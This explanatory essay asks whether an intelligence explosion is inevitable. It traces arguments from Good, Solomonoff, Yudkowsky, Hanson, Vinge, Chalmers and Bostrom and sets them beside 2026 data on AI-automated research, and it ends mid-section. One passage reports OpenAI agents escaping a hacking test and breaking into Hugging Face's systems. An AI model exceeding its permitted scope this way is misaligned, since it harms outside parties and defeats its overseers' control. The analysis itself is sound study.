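# Is an intelligence explosion inevitable? The argument from firms' incentive to automate AI research

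## The claim and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress so sharp that it compresses years of advances into months or less. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines. For decades, mainly philosophers, futurists and a few computer scientists discussed it. It now concerns the companies that build AI, whose own systems write most of their code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should prepare for the possibility now. Its signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

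Some people go further and hold that, barring catastrophe, an intelligence explosion is inevitable. Their argument rests on what firms have reason to do, and it has four steps:

1. AI systems become able to do the engineering that improves AI, meaning the software and in time the hardware.
2. Firms put them to this work because it pays.
3. Better AI then speeds up its own further improvement, strongly enough for progress to run away.
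4. Nothing stops the process.

The conclusion needs all four, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

AI might never become good enough to do all the work of building a model. In the June 2026 Anthropic essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide that work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing what to try next). They accept that the judgement of a great researcher may not come from adding more data and computing power. Progress would then depend on a new idea, and until someone had it, firms could not automate all the work, however much they wanted to. Favaro and Clark think this unlikely, because every capability they can measure has followed the same upward curve. That is some evidence, but good judgement about what to work on is among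 the hardest things to measure.

Firms also might not give AI the work even once it can do it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call AI research automatable once AI, working alone, can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. They add that people might keep the jobs anyway, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. Still, this step in the argument is stronger than it looks, because it doesn't need every firm to automate. One firm at the frontier would be enough to start with, and its rivals would then have to choose between automating too and falling behind.

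Even if firms fully automate AI research, so that AI systems do every task without human labour, progress could still slow down. Each improvement may take more research effort than the last, which economists call diminishing returns, or a scarce input may become a bottleneck that holds back everything else. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asks whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same. If they do, the better algorithms support twice as much AI research labour, which doubles quality again, and so on. If they don't, each round adds less than the one before and the process fades, even though AI systems are still doing all the research. Cunningham and colleagues show that an intelligence explosion does not follow solely from machines being able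 to design better machines, although Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

In a halfway case, AI could get rapidly better at the narrow task of improving algorithms, where a program can check the results, and much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a real possibility, in which progress accelerates inside the laboratory but barely affects the wider economy.

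Finally, an otherwise runaway process could be interrupted, for example by a war, a collapse in the supply of chips or electricity, a law, or a company's own decision. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused some of its training work while it tightened security, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Only one firm paused, and only part of its work, but the example shows that the fourth step is a claim about people's decisions as well as about accidents.

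### How companies build and run AI systems

Systems like ChatGPT and Claude are built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable values. In training, a company feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts those values to improve its predictions. In later rounds, the model attempts problems in fields such as mathematics or coding, and training reinforces whatever led to success. The largest training runs can take three months or more.

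Running a finished model, whether to answer a user or to work as an agent, is called inference. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself using tools such as a code editor. Inference matters to the argument because one finished model can run as a great many copies at once. Chan and colleagues estimate how many. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than present systems do. Even the low end, two million, is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

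Those researchers, human or artificial, also need to run experiments. Before a company commits months of computing to an idea, its staff test it in other, usually smaller, training runs. These experiments use most of the company's research compute, meaning computing hardware and the calculations it performs. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of models that the public would use, and the other 90% went to experiments. Training, inference and experiments all use the same chips, so a company that filled its data centres with millions of AI researchers would have few chips left for their experiments.

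At the end of 2026, AI agents do a large part of this work but direct very little of it. They write code, run experiments, monitor training runs and find bugs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update with data up to October, estimates that agents working alone succeed at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate is 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Agents still rarely did high-level planning in August, as Help Net Security reported, and people set the priorities, judged the results and decided what to develop or release. The situation is similar at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that progress there was around twice as fast as before, with AI mostly assisting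 people rather than working autonomously. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### The software loop and the hardware loop

AI improves through software and hardware progress. Software progress means better algorithms, data and methods that get more from the same compute. One measure of it is the compute needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone had cut this compute by a factor of 700 by 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. More efficient training lets a company train a more capable model on the chips it already has, and more efficient inference lets it run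 more copies.

Hardware progress means more chips or better ones. AI already helps engineers design chips, but factories still have to make them, and new factories take years to build.

This difference in timing is why so much of the debate concerns software. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, whereas a hardware improvement usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. If AI is going to produce years of progress in months, software is the likelier route. "Almost immediately" slightly overstates the speed, since an entirely new model may need months of training before it can help with research. Companies can avoid some of that delay by improving an existing model after its main training run, but nobody yet knows how far such improvements can go.

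The slower loop runs through money as well as design. Better AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and more chips make for better AI and more copies of it. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop. Chip production has been doubling roughly every year, and in the past each doubling of investment in chips has produced about five times as much computing power. But it says loops of this kind would take about five to 20 years to transform the world, while the software loop, which best fits the word "explosion", might take months.

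### Recursive self-improvement

The usual name for AI systems helping to build better AI systems is recursive self-improvement, and people who use it often talk past each other. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill sorted out the competing meanings in a July 2026 note for METR. Everyone agrees that the term refers to feedback from what models can do to how models improve. They disagree about how much feedback it takes:

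- For some, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk, any feedback will do.
- The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.
- Favaro and Clark reserve it for full autonomy, meaning an AI system that designs and develops its own successor.

Recursive self-improvement is already happening if any feedback counts, but by Favaro and Clark's definition it hasn't happened yet. One person can therefore say that it has begun and another that it may be years away, and both can be right. Clark himself has used the term both ways. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records Clark's distinction between a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and compounds.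 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, was thinking of a "seed AI" that would understand and modify itself. Companies now take a less direct route, in which agents help to train a new model that then replaces the old one.

Lambert's condition takes a little arithmetic to explain. In exponential growth the doubling time stays the same, so something that doubles in twelve months doubles again in the next twelve. In faster-than-exponential growth the doubling time shrinks, say from twelve months to nine and then to a little under seven. If every doubling kept taking three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many of them would fit into four years. The strictest definition of an intelligence explosion, which Cunningham and colleagues use, is based on this kind of growth and requires AI capabilities to go to infinity in finite time. No real process could do that, because researchers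 have to solve some problems in sequence, as Chan and colleagues note, and hardware speed is limited. Chan and colleagues use a much weaker definition, which requires only years of progress in months or less.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This condition matters because if a company speeds up after buying many more chips, the chips may fully explain it. By the estimates they collect, staff numbers at the leading companies have risen two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. By their rough calculation, the feedback from AI was getting stronger in 2026 but was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

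Full automation of AI research could happen without self-sustaining acceleration if diminishing returns are steep. In principle, acceleration could also become self-sustaining, at least temporarily, while people still do some of the work.

### Senses of "inevitable"

Someone who calls an intelligence explosion inevitable may mean only that it is certain to happen eventually. This claim is hard to refute because it sets no deadline. It is also easy to confuse with the weaker claim that AI will eventually far exceed human ability, which might happen without an explosion if AI improved at a steady pace for a century.

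Other people mean that it is likely soon. Some such claims have been wrong. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and 2023 passed without them. A more recent forecast, by Clark in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), gives a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. This forecast is about automation and leaves open whether runaway progress would follow.

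A month after that forecast, Clark and Favaro wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". The two statements are compatible, because something can be likely and still depend on what people decide. Clark and Favaro say that what happens next depends on whether the technical trend continues and on "what we choose to do if it does". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) similarly reports that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but insists that the laboratories could stop, or that others could stop them.

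"Likely unless people choose otherwise" is the most modest of these senses, but much depends on which people must choose. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If a slowdown works only when nearly everyone joins, each firm can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little. Someone could therefore accept that the outcome depends entirely on human choices and still expect an intelligence explosion.

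## The first arguments, 1965 to 1998

Some years before he published the famous version of his argument, Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He wrote that whether this ended in utopia or in the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

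Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described how it might come about. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce one with that of the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

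I. J. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good argues that this would lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

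Most of Good's argument is close to true by definition. If people designed the first machine, and the machine is a much better designer than people, it ought to be able to improve on its own design. The word "explosion" is harder to justify, because Good doesn't say how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to make. Suppose the second machine is half as good again as the first, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. The machines then keep improving forever, but none is ever twice as good as the first. Yudkowsky, who later began a long paper with Good's paragraph, recast the question as one about the returns on reinvested intelligence.

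Good attached a condition to the "last invention" line that people often leave out when they quote it. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in Rough Type's *The last invention*. This is a strange safeguard, since people would be relying on the machine to explain how to restrain it. It also affects only whether people would welcome the explosion, not whether it would happen. Despite his worry, Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

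By 1965 Good had also abandoned 1978 as the date for the machine and thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which suggests he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but doesn't count against his claim about what would follow if one were built. In 1962 he had allowed that machines might hit a ceiling and be merely "fantastically useful", able to translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though without much inspiration. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

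### What the machine would be worth

Good's 1965 paper also contains the earliest economic form of the argument. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought that if people could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost, and that no number of ordinary human brains could substitute for it.

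To decide how much to spend on the machine, Good estimated its value. He started from an existing estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", though he added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, and he expected even that to be hard to raise before the machine existed.

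On those figures, an investor who received the whole value could accept odds of one in a billion, but no investor would receive it all. Keynes did not collect £100,000 million, and an invention's benefit to the world is a poor guide to what its maker earns. Good therefore gave a reason for humanity, or perhaps a government, to build the machine. He had written in 1962 that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. The claim that firms will automate AI research because it is profitable depends instead on the return to the firm.

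Bowden's objection also has a simpler answer that doesn't require ultraintelligence. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive but training the next would cost very little, because the first machine's memory could be copied to it. He also expected the price of hardware to halve about every four years. At some point a machine with ordinary human ability would be cheaper than a human, and firms would then have a reason to buy it even if it never became more intelligent.

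### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff's paper was also an early attempt to put dates and equations on the explosion. He imagined machines with roughly human problem-solving ability joining the computer scientists whose work makes computing cheaper. Let c be the size of this mixed community, counted so that the human community at the start is 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. He then assumed:

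- dc/dt = R x
- d(ln x)/dt = A c

In the first equation, the community grows at a rate equal to spending multiplied by what each dollar buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at about 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years when only the original community is at work. When the community is twice that size, the doubling takes two years. Putting the two equations together gives:

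- dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, the community's growth rate rises faster than its size, so c reaches infinity on a definite date.

In Solomonoff's model, the time until the infinity depends on the annual budget, R. If R = 1, one year's spending at the starting prices would buy machines equal to the entire human computer science community, and Solomonoff put the infinity about four and a half years away. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, so a hundredfold cut in spending delays the infinity by roughly 17 years. Any positive budget eventually reaches it. This is probably the purest version of the inevitability claim, though it holds only inside the model.

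Solomonoff also estimated the cost. In 1985, hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost perhaps $10 million, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. He expected falling prices to reduce that to $100 million over 40 years. From then on, spending $10 million a year would lead to the infinity in about 11 years, or around 2036. He assumed that someone would have worked out how to make the machines intelligent. He thought the main obstacle was a general theory of problem solving, which might take anything from one year to 50. Neither the General Problem Solver, from the 1950s, nor the more recent Eurisko had managed to improve its own methods.

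Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because he thought that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He expected growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years, which he compared to getting relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and digital computers in a single year instead of a century. He was least confident in the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He admitted that the expectation of further discoveries rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

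### The halving series

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, reached a similar result with much less mathematics in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". Its opening, quoted in Papworth (2005), *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, restates a familiar trend in three steps: computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, then every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. If the researchers are AI systems running on the computers they improve, doubling the computers' speed lets them do two years of work in one calendar year.

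| Doubling | Researchers' speed while they work on it | Calendar time it takes | Total time so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2× | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4× | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8× | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512× | about a day and a half | just under 4 years |

The first n doublings take 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years in total. This is always less than four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. In the version of the argument that Hanson later quoted, the four years begin around 2035, when computers were expected to match the human brain.

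The arithmetic is right, so any objection has to be to the assumptions. Yudkowsky's series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one takes twice as much thought as the last, the extra speed exactly cancels the extra difficulty, and computers go on doubling in speed every two years. If each takes three times as much, the doublings take 2 years, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster. Economists later turned this into a formal condition. Chess gives some idea of how harsh diminishing returns can be. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, pointed out in a reply to Good that more than 30 years of exponential growth in computing power and in the performance of algorithms raised the ratings of chess programs only linearly. But a chess rating is just one scale, and linear gains on it might still be very valuable.

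The series also treats thinking speed as the only thing that research needs. Yudkowsky was more careful in 2008. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked what would happen if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had to use computers from 1998, or were given computers from 2018. He doubted that their progress would slow down or speed up in proportion to the speed of the machines. This is good evidence against assuming that faster tools mean equally faster research. It is weaker evidence about AI researchers, because a faster computer doesn't speed up an Intel engineer's brain but would speed up a mind that runs on it. A participant in the Vinge singularity discussion, an online debate about Vinge's ideas, objected that progress had accelerated for most of the last hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of the "processors", meaning human brains. So faster thinking isn't necessary for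 faster progress, though it might be enough.

Yudkowsky's series also leaves out manufacturing. Suppose that only half of the original two years went on thinking, and the other half on making and installing the new chips. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, but never less than one, so even researchers who thought infinitely fast could only double the original pace. After four years, when Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity, the researchers would have finished two doublings, the same number as without AI, and started on a third.

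In *Re*, a message to a mailing list, Eugene Leitl (1996) denied that computer power was doubling every two years. He argued that hardware was already close to saturation, that memory was hardly getting faster, and that the methods for printing circuits onto chips would soon reach their limits. He was too pessimistic about computing power as a whole, which kept growing enormously. But from the mid-2000s the clock speed of individual processors nearly stopped rising, and most of the growth came from running more of them in parallel. This fits Solomonoff's model, in which researchers become more numerous, better than Yudkowsky's, in which each one becomes faster. More researchers help only to the extent that they can divide up the work.

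### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson took the idea seriously and made the most developed criticism of it in the 1990s. In *Singularity*, another mailing-list message, Hanson (1998) called Yudkowsky's argument the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive economic growth. A few months earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he had worked out what such growth would require. Computing power had been doubling every two years for half a century, while consumption per person doubled only about every 35 years, and Hanson asked what could make consumption grow at a pace similar to that of computing power.

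Hanson's answer was that even the worst investment anyone makes would need a very high return. Investors fund projects in order from best to worst and stop at the one that only just pays enough to be worth saving for. That return depends on how impatient people are and how fast they are getting richer, since people who expect to be richer tomorrow need a larger reward for going without today. He wrote this as r = p + a·g, where r is the market rate of return, p is the rate at which people discount the future (about 3% a year), a is their aversion to risk (about 1) and g is the growth of consumption per person. With growth at 2%, the return is 5%. For consumption to grow by 50% a year, the worst project that anyone funds would have to return about 53%.

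A technology could therefore make a handful of projects extremely profitable and barely affect growth. Hanson thought competition would keep those few projects from pulling up the average. Nobody owns the right to try most projects, so rivals race to be first, and they start as soon as they expect an ordinary return, even if everyone would do better by waiting. By 1998, for example, Microsoft had very attractive investments open to it because its operating system dominated the market. But companies had earlier competed openly for that position, and they had tried harder and spent more because they could see how valuable it would be.

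This part of Hanson's argument weakens the case for an economic explosion but supports the claim that firms will automate research. It suggests that firms might spend the gains from AI on competing with each other, and so never earn unusual profits. It also suggests that firms won't wait until automating research is hugely profitable, because someone will begin as soon as it looks likely to cover its costs.

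Hanson's other obstacle was bottlenecks. If electricity cost almost nothing to generate, he wrote, the economy would hardly change in the short run, because most of what consumers pay for is its transport. Bottlenecks had also limited the gains from cheap computing, since it still took years to train professionals who understood both computers and the fields that could use them. To avoid bottlenecks, a technology would have to improve nearly every kind of input, and Hanson couldn't see how any single technology would do so quickly. He thought all new technologies together might, and by extending the historical trend he estimated that very fast growth would start around 2150.

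But AI that could do any human job is about as broad as a technology can be. Hanson's list of possible bottlenecks includes specialised labour, advertising, legal adjudication and regulatory approval, which are mostly work done by people. It also includes land, raw materials and energy, which greater intelligence would ease more slowly. Hanson later became more sympathetic. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he described economic history as a series of abrupt jumps in growth rate and suggested that another might be close, probably caused by machines with human-level intelligence.

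His 1998 test was also about growth in the whole economy, so AI could improve very fast inside a few companies without meeting it. The test applies more strongly to computer hardware, because making chips takes factories, specialised machines, pure materials and a lot of electricity.

### The hardware loop in practice

AI now helps design the chips it runs on. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to place blocks of circuitry on a chip. It places them one at a time, receives a score at the end for qualities such as short wiring, and learns over many attempts which placements score well. It could produce a layout in under six hours, where human engineers might take months, and Google has used it on several generations of its own AI chips. Researchers disagree about how much better it is than other software.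 A team at the University of California, San Diego, tested a version of the method and found that older techniques often did as well or better. Google replied that the team had not first trained the system on earlier chips, which it needed to perform well. In late 2025 Goldie and Mirhoseini launched a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate much more of chip design.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, comes closer to what Solomonoff and Yudkowsky had in mind, because it improves the computing behind the models it runs on. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Alexander Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources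 worldwide. They also reported that it made a kernel, a small program that does much of the heavy calculation in training, 23% faster on average. It found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming chip too, though other design software found the same improvement independently.

At Google's scale these savings are worth a great deal of money, but they are far from a doubling. The 23% gain in the kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, because training involves a lot of other work. It would take about 69 cuts of 1% to halve the training time. AlphaEvolve also needs a test that a computer can run automatically, and such a test is much easier to devise for a kernel than for the question of what sort of chip to build next.

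A finished chip design still has to be manufactured. An advanced chip spends around three months in the factory, going through hundreds of steps, many of which have to happen in order. Adding factories takes even longer, partly because the companies that equip them have their own factories and waiting lists. AI might shorten some of this by finding faults sooner or scheduling the machines better. To remove most of the delay, AI would have to take over construction and manufacturing as well as speed up chip design.

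## From possible to inevitable, 1993 to 2014

Good, Solomonoff and Yudkowsky mostly considered what would happen after somebody built a sufficiently intelligent machine. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave a reason to think that somebody would build one, and wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He used "singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway progress he expected to follow.

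His reason was competition. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and Vinge thought these advantages so attractive that banning the work would only ensure that somebody else got them first. The work would go on even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He also expected competition to undermine safety rules, because a machine with strict enough rules built in would be less capable than one without them.

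Vinge's argument is powerful partly because nobody has to decide to build a superhuman machine, as long as firms and armies keep taking the next useful step. But it is a much stronger argument against a ban in one country than against a worldwide ban. If every country stopped, somebody would have to cheat to get the technology first, and Vinge took it for granted that somebody would. Cheating would be easy if a small team could do the work on ordinary computers, but much harder if the work took a giant data centre that other countries could see.

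Vinge's "if" allowed for the possibility that the singularity would never happen. He described a future without one, in which the brain proved far more powerful than any computer and hardware stopped improving in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design work. So he already thought the outcome might depend on automating engineering. He also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That range is looser than his thirty-year forecast and still has a few years left.

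### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wanted sceptics to say exactly which step they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

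1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So, before too long, there will be AI++.

He attached the words "absent defeaters" to every line.

For premise 1, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentators, he gave evolution a smaller role and took seriously the worry that human evolution needed extraordinary luck. Intelligent beings can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, so its evolution on Earth may tell us little about how hard it is to produce.

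Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is extendible because people can improve the algorithm and train for longer. AI companies went on to use it, and their models have kept improving with better algorithms, more data and more compute. Premise 2 therefore looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

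Premise 3 is a more exact version of Good's argument. If each machine can design one that is better by at least some fixed proportion, the series will eventually pass any given level. At 10% per generation, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times the starting point.

Chalmers was deliberately cautious about dates. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. He thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100 but would have been surprised to see it within 30 years. This caution makes the argument easier to defend but the conclusion much weaker. Suppose AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, and it arrives 30 years after AI+. Intelligence would then double about every four and a half years, which is slower than the traditional two-year doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. That would still transform the world, but it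 wouldn't compress years of progress into months. Someone could accept all of Chalmers's premises and still deny that an intelligence explosion in that sense will happen. Chalmers did think "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps, because the machines doing the work would run on very fast hardware.

### How much rests on "absent defeaters"

Chalmers calls something a defeater if it stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters and shortages. Motivational defeaters include a lack of desire to continue and active efforts to prevent such systems from being created.

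Chalmers moves from "could" to "will" by assuming that anyone who can do something will do it, provided they want to enough and their circumstances are reasonably favourable.

Massimo Pigliucci, in an article published by the IEET, a technology think tank, took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. That would make the argument trivial, since anything will happen if nothing gets in its way. But Chalmers's paper rules this reading out. If AI+ weren't clever enough to design anything better than itself, that would count against premise 3. It wouldn't be a defeater, because a defeater blocks an ability the machine has, and here the machine would lack the ability.

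The line is harder to draw for shortages, as Chalmers admits. AI researchers might have good ideas for a successor but too few chips to test them. Chalmers's argument survives if the shortage is a defeater, but premise 3 is false if the shortage means the researchers were never able to build the successor. Chalmers thought this made little difference for his purposes. It matters a lot for predicting what will happen, because a lack of chips is an ordinary business problem and could last for years.

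He couldn't rule out a world war or a technological accident that ended progress before AI arrived, or a disaster caused by the machines themselves. He noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources such as energy, though he expected energy to last for many generations of AI+. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the possibility of disaster offers little comfort, because anything bad enough to end progress in AI permanently would probably be a global catastrophe itself.

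Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. As AI came closer, most people might decide they didn't want it, and governments might use legal, financial or military means to prevent it. The machines might also be unwilling to build their successors, either because people designed them that way or because the machines saw that doing so wasn't in their interests. The legal scholar Peter Salib has since developed this last idea, arguing that an AI system that couldn't control its successor's goals might have good reason not to create one.

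So "absent defeaters" covers much more than "barring catastrophe". A treaty that everyone obeyed would be a defeater, and so would a general loss of interest. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, one of the 26 commentators, read Chalmers as saying that AI++ was likely but "not quite inevitable". The claim that it is inevitable barring catastrophe also assumes that enough people will want to continue and that the rest won't be able to stop them.

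Chalmers considered a simpler argument for that premise, which is that a single AI+ strongly motivated to create greater AI+ might be enough to make the rest inevitable. He thought this might be right if such a machine came first. If it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to control it.

Chalmers also reported a conversation at West Point, the US military academy, that supports Vinge. He asked cadets and staff whether the American government might try to prevent AI because of the danger. The consensus was that it wouldn't, because preventing AI at home would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

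Bales and colleagues argue more generally that, without a global body that can enforce a permanent ban, reluctance to develop AI and efforts to prevent it will probably be local and temporary. Governments and companies have strong military and business reasons to develop AI, and to do it before their rivals. This is a good argument that an explosion will happen eventually, if it is possible, but a weaker argument that it will happen soon, because a temporary ban could last for decades. The argument also depends on current politics, which could change if enough governments became frightened.

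### Incentives

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, looked more closely at motivation in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They listed several things that might delay human-level AI, including an end to the rapid improvement of chips, social collapse, and disinclination. Their list of things that might bring it sooner included two incentives. As programs match people at more kinds of work, employers will want to replace workers with cheaper and more reliable machines. And once AI looks close, companies and governments will see a huge advantage in having it first, which could start an arms race.

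Firms can want to save on labour without anyone believing in an intelligence explosion. The wish to be first is less predictable, because people who expect an explosion have more reason to race for it but also more reason to fear it and support a ban. Neither incentive shows that automating AI research in particular would be profitable.

Muehlhauser and Salamon also gave a reason progress might be fast once the first human-level AI existed. If software took much longer to develop than hardware, plenty of cheap computing power would already exist when the right program arrived, and people could immediately run a huge number of copies of it. They called this a computing overhang. The overhang would be smaller if building the first system took most of the world's best chips, though its developer could still use those chips to run copies after training ended.

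Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, made the most general form of the argument from possible to inevitable in *Superintelligence* (2014). He conjectured that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. This has the same structure as Chalmers's argument, with "effort doesn't stop" in place of "absent defeaters". It also sets no deadline, so it can't support a claim about the next few years.

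### Bostrom on speed

Bostrom had more to say about how long the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence, or takeoff, would last. Katja Grace summarised his chapter on the subject for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a moderate or fast takeoff much more likely than a slow one. His reasoning starts from an equation:

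- rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to produce one more unit of intelligence. At some point, which Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself starts to supply most of the effort. From then on, any improvement in the system also increases the effort going into the next one.

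In Bostrom's example of a rapid takeoff, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. You can get these figures by assuming that people supply a constant amount of effort and that the system supplies an equal amount at the start. The system's contribution then grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. Recalcitrance is always 1/I, so it falls as intelligence rises. Without the system's help, people would double its intelligence every 18 months. With its help, dI/dt = k × I × (1 + I), where I starts at 1 and k is about 0.0385 per month.

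The assumption about recalcitrance matters far more than the others. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only that:

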